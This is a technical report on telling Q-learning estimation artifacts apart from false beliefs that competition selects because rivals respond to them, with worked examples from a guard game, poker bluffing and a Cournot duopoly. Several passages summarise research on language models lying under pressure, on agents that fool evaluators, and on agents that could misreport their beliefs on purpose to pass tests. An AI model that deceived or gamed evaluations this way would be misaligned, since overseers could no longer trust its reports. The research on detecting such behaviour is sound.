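# Telling estimator artifacts from strategically selected false beliefs in AI agents

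## What it means for an AI agent to hold a distorted belief

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue an objective. Most agents choose using internal estimates, such as how much reward an action will bring, what will happen next, or how likely a claim is to be true. A belief distortion is a systematic error in one of these estimates, meaning that the estimate repeatedly misses the truth in the same direction, whereas random errors average out.

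An invented game shows why the source of such a gap matters. A program guards a position worth 2 points. When a rival attacks, the program can retreat and keep 1 point, or fight and end up with 0. This program estimates that fighting is worth 1.5 points, so it fights where a program with accurate estimates would retreat.

The learning rule could have produced the 1.5. Perhaps a fight opens up several follow-up moves, and the rule values fighting by the largest of its noisy estimates for those moves, which is too high on average. The error would then have arisen however the rivals responded to it. That would make it an estimator artifact, a distortion that the learning rule, the model class or the data produces by itself.

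The false number could also be there because it raises the guard's score. Suppose rivals can tell that this guard always fights. A rival loses 1 point by attacking it and nothing by staying away, so rivals stay away and the guard keeps its 2 points. An accurate guard, known to retreat, draws attacks and ends with 1. Developers who keep whichever program scores best will keep the one with the false number. The estimate is as wrong as before, because a fight would still earn the guard 0, but it is now a strategically selected distortion, meaning that training or competition has kept it because other agents respond to it in a way that raises the holder's payoff.

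An engineer who inspects the program's memory finds the same 1.5 in both cases, but the remedy differs. More data or a better learning rule should remove the artifact, whereas a better-informed replacement for the second guard would score worse and be eliminated under the same competition. This matters for the common hope that pressure to perform well will by itself push AI systems toward accurate beliefs.

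### What can count as a belief

Whether the word "belief" applies to machines is contested. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, treats beliefs as a kind of representational state distinguished by the standards of correctness that govern them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add the requirement that the state guide what the system does. For this report, it is enough to combine these two ideas and define a belief as an internal estimate that can be true or false and that the agent acts on.

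The plainest case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard vocabulary. At each step the agent is in a state (under attack), takes an action (fight), receives a reward (points) and passes to a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. Its value estimate, or Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is its estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. The basic version of Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, and revises an entry after each step:

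$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, is the reward plus the agent's discounted estimate of the most it can get from the new state. Each step moves the old entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the target.

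In the simplest version of the guard's game, a fight ends play, so there is no next state and the target is just the reward. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and a reward of 0, one fight lowers the entry from 1.5 to 1.35, and twenty fights lower it to about 0.18. So if the entry stays inflated, either something keeps pushing it up or the fights that would correct it hardly ever happen, as when rivals leave the guard alone.

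François-Lavet and colleagues state that the table version converges on the optimal values if states and actions are discrete and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof also assumes that the environment is fixed, which isn't true when other agents in it are learning. Large problems require a neural network instead of a table, and the guarantee no longer holds when one is used.

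An observer can read this kind of belief directly, by looking up the table entry or by feeding the state to the network and reading the output. To find the true value, the observer can have the agent take the action many times, following its policy after each one, and then average the rewards. The true value depends on what the other agents are doing at the time, so any claim that an estimate is wrong has to specify their behavior.

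Distorted beliefs can also appear in an agent's learned world model, the estimate of how the world responds to its actions that it uses for planning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) distinguishes the true causal structure of the environment from the agent's subjective model of it. In one of its examples, an AI weather reporter learns that its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A capable reporter stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from its other measurements or from what is usual. A reporter whose model still tied the gauge to the wind would guess too low on every windy day, which is a distortion in the sense used here. An observer can check a world model by comparing its predictions with what happens, as long as the model and the observer describe the world in the same variables. Friedl and colleagues explicitly assume that they do.

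With a language model the reading becomes inferential, because no labelled entry holds the probability that the model assigns to a claim. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a purely behavioural definition: an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned a similar idea into a measurement. They worked in three domains, with 500 cases in each: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. About every case they put 16 differently worded requests to each model. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted one hidden number per case, a degree of belief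 $z$ between 0 and 1, under the restriction that the chance of a "yes" decision must rise with $z$:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $a_j$ is the model's answer to request $j$ and logit is the logarithm of the odds. (The $\alpha_j$ here is a fitted constant, unrelated to the learning rate.) For highly capable models, a $z$ inferred from one group of answers ranked the held-out answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Weaker models did much less well. So in capable models "belief" earns its keep as a summary of behaviour, although, as Smolin and Wilder concede, a sceptic could accept every result and still refuse the word. Probes, small separate models that decode a language model's internal activations, offer a route from the inside, though a probe that looks accurate can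 be tracking something other than truth.

### Bias and random error

One training run that ends at 1.5 does not establish a distortion. Suppose the guard trains ten times from scratch with different random seeds. If the ten estimates scatter between −2 and 2 and average about 0, the 1.5 was bad luck. If they cluster around 1.5, the estimate is biased. Bias is the average estimate over repeated trainings minus the true value:

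$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}(s,a)\big] - Q(s,a)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the learned estimate and $Q$ the true value. François-Lavet and colleagues split expected squared error in supervised learning along the same line, into squared bias and variance (plus noise in the outcomes themselves). The variance that comes from having a limited sample goes to zero as the data grow. Bias may not. A model too simple to express the truth stays wrong with unlimited data, while some other biases fade as estimates become less noisy.

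### Belief and report

A report is what an agent says or signals, and it can differ from what the agent estimates. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the system assesses to be false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood the system assesses to be true. Only incompetence in this sense involves a false belief.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured accuracy and honesty separately. They put each language model in a setting that gave it a reason to lie about a fact, such as drafting a press statement, and then asked it about the same fact in neutral terms. They scored accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the truth, and honesty by comparing the pressured answer with the neutral one. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with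 accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Anyone who treated the pressured statements as beliefs would have wrongly attributed false beliefs to the larger models.

The neutral answer is also a report, though one given under less pressure. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such answers leave out. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability contained all the information the model was using, the diagnosis would not improve predictions of the patient's real condition. It did improve them in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though not by much for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder similarly found that, for the best models, one stated probability recovers over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all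 the answers. Stated probabilities are therefore decent evidence of what capable models believe, but not proof, since Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated agent could misreport on purpose and still pass their tests.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct during training. An agent that predicts what its evaluator would accept behaves just like an honest one until it meets a case the evaluator gets wrong. Such an agent can give systematically false answers even if its model of the world is accurate.

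### A bluff is not a distorted belief

In game theory, a best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. For example, a rival's best response to a guard that always fights is to stay away. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. If a successful attack earns the rival 1 point, then "attack" and "retreat" form an equilibrium in the guard's game, because either side would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone. "Stay away" and "fight if attacked" form another equilibrium, in which the guard earns more. The false 1.5 moves play from the first equilibrium to the second.

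In poker, agents profit from false beliefs in a different way. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, had two programs learn against each other for 100,000 games of a small poker variant, with one private card each and one shared public card. The first was a deep Q-network, which applies Q-learning to a neural network. The second used counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that tracks how much better the alternatives to each past action would have done and so moves toward a Nash equilibrium. Začiragić and colleagues then logged another 100,000 games and counted bluffs. In their formal definition, which their detectors approximate, a player with hand $h$ bluffs with action $a$ when

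$$s(h) < \mathbb{E}_{h' \sim \mu}\big[s(h')\big] \quad\text{and}\quad u(h,a) > u(h,a_{\text{passive}})$$

where $s$ is the strength of a hand, $\mu$ is the opponent's belief about the hand after seeing the action, and $u$ is expected payoff. In words, the opponent takes the hand to be stronger than it is, and the raise pays better than checking or calling. Both programs bluffed, and their opponents folded to between 34 and 39 per cent of the bluffs, depending on the program and the detector.

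In this case, the opponent holds the false belief. The bluffing program receives its own card as input and makes no error about it. It also doesn't need to overestimate the value of raising. If the opponent folds 36 per cent of the time, a raise that loses whenever the opponent stays in is still better than folding if the pot is more than about 1.8 times the chips at risk. The Q-network's value estimates may well have been wrong, since its opponent changed from game to game, and Začiragić and colleagues did not check them. But that would be a separate error, which a program doesn't need in order to bluff.

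*DeepStack* (2017) describes a program for full-scale poker that tracks its own "range", the probability of each hand it could be holding given how it has played. The program updates this range alongside its actual cards, and the two need not match. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) studies the kind of network that DeepStack uses to estimate values, and points out that wrong predictions could make the strategy highly exploitable. A poker program therefore benefits from misleading its opponent, but misjudging values can harm it. The guard is a stranger case because the agent benefits from its own error.

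### Learning, selection and three tests

Learning changes an agent's estimates based on data. In Q-learning, for example, each update depends on the gap between estimate and outcome, so the process is at least directed at accuracy. Selection keeps or discards agents, parameters or designs according to payoff, and accuracy matters only as far as it affects the score. For example, a developer might train a hundred guards with different seeds, some of which value fighting at 0 and others at 1.5, and keep the ten top scorers. The guards at 1.5 remain if rivals can tell the guards apart, but they lose points and are discarded if rivals can't and attack them all.

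The two processes often occur together. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it toward answers that people rate highly. Training on prediction is learning in the sense above. Training on ratings is closer to selection, because it rewards what the rater likes, and the rater is another agent who responds to the model's answers. Selection need not produce error, however. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a process that maximised genetic fitness helped to produce human beings, who track the truth in at least some domains.

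Researchers already make a similar distinction about what AI systems say. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) treats flattery by a language model as a possible artifact of its training data, and does not call it strategic without evidence that the flattery serves a goal. No single publication appears to offer a set of tests for making this distinction about an agent's own beliefs. The three tests proposed below draw on work on learning algorithms, game theory and the evolution of beliefs.

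An artifact should shrink or shift when the data or the estimator changes, while a strategically selected distortion should come back for as long as selection by payoff continues. If the other agents make the same moves as before but can no longer react to what the agent believes, a selected distortion should lose its advantage and an artifact should stay the same. A selected distortion should also grow or fade with the strategic payoff, meaning what the agent gains when others respond to its belief. Changing that payoff should not affect an artifact as long as the estimation problem is the same.

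## How learning rules produce inflated estimates

An estimator artifact depends on two things, the learning procedure and the data that go into it. Write $A$ for the procedure, including its model class (the set of functions it can fit), $D$ for a data set that comes from a distribution $P$, and $q$ for the true value. The procedure outputs the estimate $A(D)$, and the bias defined earlier becomes

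$$b(A,P) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim P}\big[A(D)\big] - q$$

where the expectation averages over all the data sets that $P$ could have produced. A distortion is an estimator artifact if $A$ and $P$ are enough to produce it. Other agents can still affect $P$. If rivals in the guard's game move erratically, their moves add noise to the guard's data, and noise can bias an estimate. But once $P$ is fixed, $b$ is the same whether or not the rivals can detect what the guard believes, and whatever they would do about it.

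The best understood artifact is overestimation bias, an upward error that occurs when an agent takes the largest of several noisy estimates as the value of its best option. Q-learning does this at every update because its target contains the term $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.

### Why the largest estimate is too high

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average. The larger of the two is $+1$ unless both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages $\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.5$.

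The general proof is short. Let $X_1, \dots, X_m$ be the estimates for $m$ actions, and let each be unbiased, so that $\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ is the true value of action $i$. Whatever the noise does, the largest estimate is at least as large as $X_j$, for every action $j$. The same must hold for the averages, so $\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i]$ is at least $\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ for every $j$, including the best action:

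$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i X_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[X_i]$$

*Self-correcting Q-Learning* (Zhu and Rigotti, 2021) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages of convex functions. Because the maximum is a convex function, the average of the maximum of noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their averages. Q-learning needs the second quantity, the value of the best action, but its targets average out to the first. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the two are equal only if every action that is truly best is certain to have the highest estimate. If two actions are equally good, their estimates would have to tie, which practically never happens with continuous noise.

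Now take ten actions, all worth 0, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The average of the highest estimate is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9 \, dx \approx 1.54$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the normal density at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $x$. The integrand weights each $x$ by the chance that one of the ten estimates lands there and the other nine land below it. If the guard's fight leads to ten such moves and the discount factor is close to 1, the target for fighting averages about 1.5, which is the guard's false number.

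The excess grows slowly with the number of options. It is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 2.04 for thirty. The figure for three comes from an example by the decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces.

More data reduce the overestimate. If the agent averages 100 independent samples for each action, the standard deviation of each estimate falls from 1 to $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and the highest of the ten estimates averages 0.154. But 100 samples each can be too few when there are many options. Van Hasselt simulated 1,000 web advertisements, each with a true click rate of 50 per cent and 100 visitors, and the highest observed rate was more than 15 percentage points too high.

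Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that people who rank their options by unbiased estimates and choose the top one should expect to be disappointed. The choice itself need not be bad. Among ten equal actions, for example, no choice is worse than any other, and only the estimate is wrong. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because when one option is far better than the rest, noise seldom lifts another above it. Smith and Winkler (2007) reaffirmed this pattern in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after finding an error in their original simulation.

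### Bounds on the error in Q-learning

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to work out what this does to Q-learning. They considered an agent that stores its values in a function approximator, such as a neural network, whose errors are independent and spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If all $m$ actions in the next state have the same true value, the target is too high on average by

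$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The fraction comes from a standard fact: the largest of $m$ numbers picked evenly at random between 0 and 1 averages $m/(m+1)$. Stretching the scale to run from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ turns this into $2\varepsilon \tfrac{m}{m+1} - \varepsilon$, which equals $\varepsilon\tfrac{m-1}{m+1}$, and the target then multiplies it by $\gamma$. With ten actions, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the excess is about 0.78.

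For errors of this kind, the formula gives an upper bound, because the excess is largest when all actions have equal true values. The excess is zero if the best action's range of possible estimates lies entirely above the second-best action's. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected large errors in navigation, where many moves lead to about equally good places, and small errors in board games, where few moves are good.

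Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, derived a lower bound that needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed or whether they are independent. All $m$ actions again have the same true value, $V$. The errors $e_a = Q(s,a) - V$ add up to zero, so the estimates are right on the whole, but they are not all correct, and $C = \tfrac{1}{m}\sum_a e_a^2$ is their mean square. Then

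$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\ge\; V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

To see why, call the largest error $M$. Since the errors add up to zero, at most $m-1$ of them are positive, and these total at most $(m-1)M$. The negative errors balance them, so their total size is also at most $(m-1)M$. The squares of the positive errors then add up to at most $(m-1)M^2$ and those of the negative errors to at most $(m-1)^2M^2$, so all the squares together add up to at most $m(m-1)M^2$. By the definition of $C$, they also add up to $mC$, so $M^2$ must be at least $C/(m-1)$.

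With ten actions and $C = 1$, the highest estimate is too high by at least 1/3. This minimum occurs when nine estimates are too high by 1/3 and the tenth is too low by 3. Such lopsided patterns are rare, and independent normal errors of about the same size give an average excess of about 1.5. As actions are added, the lower bound falls but the typical excess rises.

The lower bound matters because it covers errors from any source, including non-random ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated this by making the true values of ten actions equal in every state, then fitting a polynomial to each action's exact values at a few states. The sampled states differed between actions, so the fitted curves differed, and the highest curve lay above the true value almost everywhere. They also found that a deep Q-network overestimated its values in all 49 Atari video games they tested, even though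 the games are deterministic.

### How the error passes back through earlier states

Q-learning learns its estimate for each state from its estimates for later states, a method called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping carries an error at one state back to the states that lead there.

Thrun and Schwartz analysed a path on which only the last move earns a reward, of 1. Let $q_d$ be the learned value of the move that comes $d$ steps before the last one, and suppose that taking the maximum adds an excess $c$ at every step. The last move has no later estimates to learn from, so $q_0 = 1$. Every earlier value satisfies $q_d = \gamma(q_{d-1} + c)$, and working back along the path gives

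$$q_d = \gamma^d + c\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^d)$$

The first term is the true value and the rest is accumulated error. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $c = 0.154$, the excess for ten equal actions with 100 samples each, the values are:

| Steps before the last move | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.77 |
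| 20 | 0.36 | 2.24 |

No move on this path can be worth more than 1, yet every learned value except the last move's is above 1. The learned values also rise with distance from the goal when they should fall, so an agent that follows them would rather be far from the goal than near it. This reversal happens whenever $\gamma > 1/(1+c)$, which here means any discount factor above 0.87. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the full excess at every step, but Thrun and Schwartz's experiments on a simulated robot went wrong in a similar way. With one type of network, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1.

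If a state leads back to itself, the agent repeatedly feeds the error back into the same estimates. An excess $c$ that recurs at every update builds up toward $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $19c$ when $\gamma = 0.95$. Van Hasselt demonstrated this with roulette in *Double Q-learning*. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or leave the table for a reward of zero. After a bet, it faced the same choice again. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, with a learning rate of $1/n$ at the $n$th update, Q-learning valued every bet at between \$22.63 and \$22.67.

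An equal error in all values would be harmless because it wouldn't change the ranking of the actions. In roulette, the error was nearly equal across the bets, but the value of walking away stayed at 0 because that action ends the game and its target contains no later estimate. Walking away therefore ranked last, even though it was the best action.

Some agents are designed to overrate untried actions so that they will explore. This overestimate is supposed to shrink with experience. But van Hasselt points out that Q-learning can also overestimate actions it has tried many times, as it did with the bets.

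### The double estimator

The highest of several noisy estimates usually has favourable noise, which is partly why it is the highest. To remedy this, van Hasselt introduced the double estimator, which picks the best action with one set of estimates and values that action with a second, independent set.

In the ten-action example, suppose the first set ranks the seventh action highest. The second set's estimate for that action is also noisy, but that noise didn't affect the choice, so it averages out. The double estimator is therefore 0 on average, the correct value.

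Double Q-learning builds this into the update. The agent keeps two tables, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and picks one at random to update after each step. When it updates $Q_A$, the target is

$$r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big)$$

where $\arg\max$ stands for the action with the highest value in $Q_A$. When it updates $Q_B$, the tables swap roles.

The double estimator is exactly right in the ten-action example only because the actions are equally good. When they differ, the first set sometimes picks a worse action, and the second set then values that action correctly, which is below the value of the best. If $p_j$ is the probability that the first set picks action $j$, and $\mu_j$ is that action's true value, the double estimator averages

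$$\sum_j p_j\,\mu_j \;\le\; \max_j \mu_j$$

A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, and it falls short if any worse action has a chance of being picked.

Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and every estimate in both sets has normal noise with standard deviation 1. The worse action has the higher estimate in the first set about 24 per cent of the time, so the double estimator averages 0.76, which is 0.24 too low. The larger estimate in the first set averages 1.20, which is 0.20 too high, and pooling both sets before taking the maximum would reduce that excess to 0.08. The double estimator can therefore be more biased than the maximum it replaces. Van Hasselt proves that this can also happen with cross-validation, which splits the data in several ways and averages the results.

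Bootstrapping also passes underestimates back to earlier states. In *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) tested Q-learning and double Q-learning in a small grid world with noisy rewards. The true value of the starting state was 0.36, but Q-learning estimated it at about 14.75 and double Q-learning at about −7.58.

For normally distributed values and many others, statisticians have proved that no estimator is unbiased for every possible set of true values. This includes Bayesian estimators, which combine the data with a prior assumption about the true values. Van Hasselt worked out a case with two options that each pay 1 or 0 with equal chance, and two samples of each. On average, the plain maximum is too high by 0.156, and a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating all average payoffs as equally likely is too high by 0.158. So if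 a distortion changes size or sign when the estimator changes, that points to an artifact, but the new estimate may still be inaccurate.

### Artifacts that fade with data and artifacts that persist

Sampling noise is the clearest case of an artifact that fades. For unbiased, independent estimates, the bias of the maximum satisfies

$$\text{bias} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \operatorname{Var}(X_i)}$$

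according to a result that van Hasselt cites. In the ten-action example, with $n$ samples per action, each variance is $1/n$ and the bound is $3/\sqrt{n}$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

With tabular Q-learning, the error is guaranteed to vanish eventually too, but the guarantee depends partly on the learning rates. According to *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (Schmitt-Förster and Sutter, 2024), the rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The rate therefore has to shrink, but slowly enough that the agent never stops learning. The rate of $1/n$ in the roulette experiment meets this condition, so the estimates would eventually have come down to the true values, even though they were still more than \$22 too high after 100,000 rounds.

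Many agents learn at a constant rate instead, so even sampling noise has a lasting effect. An entry that moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward each new reward is a weighted average dominated by recent rewards. If the rewards have variance 1, the variance of the entry settles at $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the standard deviation is about 0.23, so the highest of ten entries, all truly worth 0, averages about 0.35 however long training continues. Lowering $\alpha$ shrinks this excess.

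Other artifacts persist because the agent's model is misspecified, meaning that its set of hypotheses excludes the truth. Thrun and Schwartz contrasted approximators of fixed size, which often keep some minimum error, with methods that store their training examples, whose error may approach zero as examples accumulate. Suppose fighting is worth 0 by day and 2 by night, but the guard's model has a single number for both. If half the attacks come by day, the number with the smallest squared error is 1, so the guard will overvalue fighting by day no matter how many attacks it experiences.

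A persistent artifact of this kind still depends on the composition of the data. If nine attacks in ten came by day, the best single number would be 0.2. It also depends on the model class, since a model with separate numbers for day and night would get both right. The polynomials of van Hasselt and colleagues show both persistent errors and errors that more data would reduce. The sixth-degree polynomials were not flexible enough to pass through all the sampled points, while the ninth-degree ones passed through them but erred more in between. More sampled states would reduce the errors between the points, but no number of samples would make a sixth-degree polynomial match the bell-shaped curve it was fitted to. Since any errors that differ between actions can inflate the maximum, persistent errors of fit can leave a permanent overestimate.

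More data also won't help if they are about the wrong actions. An agent that gathers its own data tends to try the actions it overrates and learn that they are worse than it thought, which Van Hasselt notes can reduce Q-learning's bias. But an agent that underrates an action may stop trying it, and then more training can leave the error unchanged. A distortion that persists with ten times as much data may therefore still be an artifact. To rule that out, an experimenter also has to vary the learning rate, the model class, and the mix of situations and actions in the data.

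## When a false belief pays because others respond to it

By definition, a strategically selected distortion would lose its advantage if the other agents' behaviour were held fixed, because that advantage depends on how they react to it. Q-learning's overestimates, by contrast, arise whether or not other agents react to them.

In the guard's game, the false 1.5 helps the guard because rivals stay away. If they attacked this guard as they attack an accurate one, it would finish 1 point behind the accurate guard. Their staying away adds 2 points to its score, so it finishes 1 point ahead.

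The same accounting works for any game. Let $U(a,\sigma)$ be an agent's true payoff when it does $a$ and the others do $\sigma$. An accurate agent does $a_0$ and the others answer with $\sigma_0$. An agent with a distorted belief does $a_b$ and the others answer with $\sigma_b$. The advantage of the distortion is then

$$U(a_b,\sigma_b) - U(a_0,\sigma_0) = \underbrace{U(a_b,\sigma_0) - U(a_0,\sigma_0)}_{\text{effect of deciding differently}} + \underbrace{U(a_b,\sigma_b) - U(a_b,\sigma_0)}_{\text{effect of the others' response}}$$

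If the accurate agent makes the best choice available against $\sigma_0$, the first term is zero or negative. Any advantage must then come from the others' response.

For training or competition to keep a false belief in this way, four conditions have to hold:

1. Other agents can detect the belief, or recognise the type of agent that holds it.
2. They respond by changing what they do.
3. The response is worth more to the holder than its worse decisions cost.
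4. Some process keeps or copies agents according to their payoffs.

This list is a synthesis. The economic models described below build in these conditions, but they don't set them out together in this form.

A label, a reputation or a record of past behaviour may be enough for rivals to detect the false belief; they don't need access to the agent's memory. Detection doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose rivals recognise the mistaken guard with probability $p$, and otherwise take it for an accurate one and attack. The mistaken guard then earns $2p$ points on average, which is more than the accurate guard's 1 point only if $p$ is above one half.

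### A firm that gains by misjudging demand

He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, revised in September 2025, work through a case in which the false belief survives unlimited data. Their setting is a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. If the firms make $a_1$ and $a_2$ units, the price is

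$$P = \beta - r\,(a_1 + a_2) + \text{noise}$$

where $\beta$ is the intercept of the demand curve and $r$ is its slope, the amount by which each extra unit lowers the price. Each unit costs $c$ to make. Let $\beta - c = 12$ and $r = 1$, so that a firm making $a_1$ units earns $a_1(12 - a_1 - a_2)$ on average.

A firm with accurate beliefs does best by making $(12 - a_2)/2$ units. When both firms do this, each makes 4 units. The margin (price minus cost) is $12 - 8 = 4$, and each firm earns 16.

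Now let one firm be certain that the slope is 0.5. It doesn't know the intercept and estimates it from the prices it sees. Because it thinks that extra output lowers the price only half as much as it really does, it makes more. He and Libgober show that a firm with a believed slope $\hat r$ settles on

$$a = \frac{\beta - c}{2\hat r + r}$$

which is 6 units here. The rival is accurate, recognises what kind of firm it faces, and cuts its output to $(12-6)/2 = 3$. The margin falls to 3, so the mistaken firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

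The firm never corrects its slope from price data. Total output is 9 and the true margin averages $12 - 9 = 3$. With a slope of 0.5, the firm concludes that the intercept minus cost is 7.5, because $7.5 - 0.5 \times 9$ is also 3. These two errors cancel at the output it observes, so it predicts the average price correctly however many prices it sees. At a total output of 8, the true margin would be 4 and the firm would predict 3.5. Even then it would revise only the intercept, because its model allows no other slope.

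The firm's error therefore comes from a misspecified model, and it would persist even if it lost the firm money. Payoffs explain why the model survives in competition with an accurate one. He and Libgober also find that the accurate model is sure to lose only to models that rule out the truth. If the mistaken firm considered a range of slopes that included 1, it could learn the correct slope in equilibrium and earn the same as everyone else.

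An accurate firm can't get the 18 just by deciding to make 6 units. If the rival cut back to 3, the accurate firm's best output would be 4.5, for a profit of 20.25. A rival that expects this has no reason to cut back to 3. The false belief commits the mistaken firm to 6 units, because by its own estimates 6 is the best reply to 3. Economists call 6 the Stackelberg output, the most profitable choice for a firm that moves first and can't change its output later.

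Other errors lead to the same output. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) consider a firm that is convinced its rival makes nothing. That firm would also produce 6 units and earn 18 in this market. A firm that believes the price depends only on its own output, an error He and Libgober call an "illusion of control", would do the same. Selection by payoff can favour making 6 units without favouring any one of these errors over the others.

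A false belief that raises one firm's profit can lower every firm's profit when they all hold it. Under He and Libgober's equations, if every firm believed the slope was 0.5, each would make 4.8 units and earn 11.5, compared with 16 if all were accurate. But a lone accurate firm entering that market would earn only about 10.2, because the mistaken firms would make 5.6 units against it and its best reply would be 3.2. Competition would therefore keep the accurate firm out, even though all the firms would earn more if they were all accurate.

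### The same firm when its rival cannot recognise it

Now suppose the rival can't tell the mistaken firm from an accurate one. If mistaken firms are rare, the rival expects an accurate opponent and stays at 4 units. This version of the example isn't worked out in He and Libgober's paper, but it follows from their assumptions.

If the mistaken firm makes $a$ units, the true margin averages $12 - (a+4) = 8 - a$. To fit this with a slope of 0.5, the firm infers an intercept minus cost of

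$$k = (8 - a) + 0.5\,(a + 4) = 10 - 0.5a$$

It then believes that making $x$ units would earn it $x\,(k - 0.5(x+4))$, which is highest at $x = k - 2 = 8 - 0.5a$. Its output settles when the amount it makes, $a$, equals this value, so $a = 8 - 0.5a$ and $a = 16/3$, about 5.3 units. The margin is $8/3$, so the firm now earns a profit of $128/9$, about 14.2, which is less than the 16 it would earn with accurate beliefs.

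The same steps work for any believed slope. If the rival stays at 4, the firm makes $8/(1+\hat r)$ units.

| Believed slope | Output if recognised | Rival's output | Profit if recognised | Output if not recognised | Profit if not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3.2 | 15.4 |
| 1 (true) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 17.3 | 4.6 | 15.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 5.3 | 14.2 |
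| 0.25 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 6.4 | 10.2 |

The most profitable belief is a slope of 0.5 when the rival recognises the firm, and the true slope when it doesn't. Overestimating the slope loses money in both cases, so only errors of a particular direction and size give the firm an advantage.

He and Libgober give a general argument for why hiding the firm's type removes the advantage. The argument assumes a single underlying game and agents who correctly know how others behave. If no one can tell accurate agents from mistaken ones, both face the same mix of opponents' behaviour. Accurate agents know the game, so they choose the best reply to that mix and never earn less than mistaken agents. He and Libgober also prove that no wrong model can outperform the correct one when an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what others do.

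Partial recognition can be enough, because small errors cost very little. Suppose a false belief leads the firm to make $4 + e$ units whatever its rival does. If the rival recognises it and cuts back, the firm earns

$$(4+e)\left(4-\tfrac{e}{2}\right) = 16 + 2e - \tfrac{e^2}{2}$$

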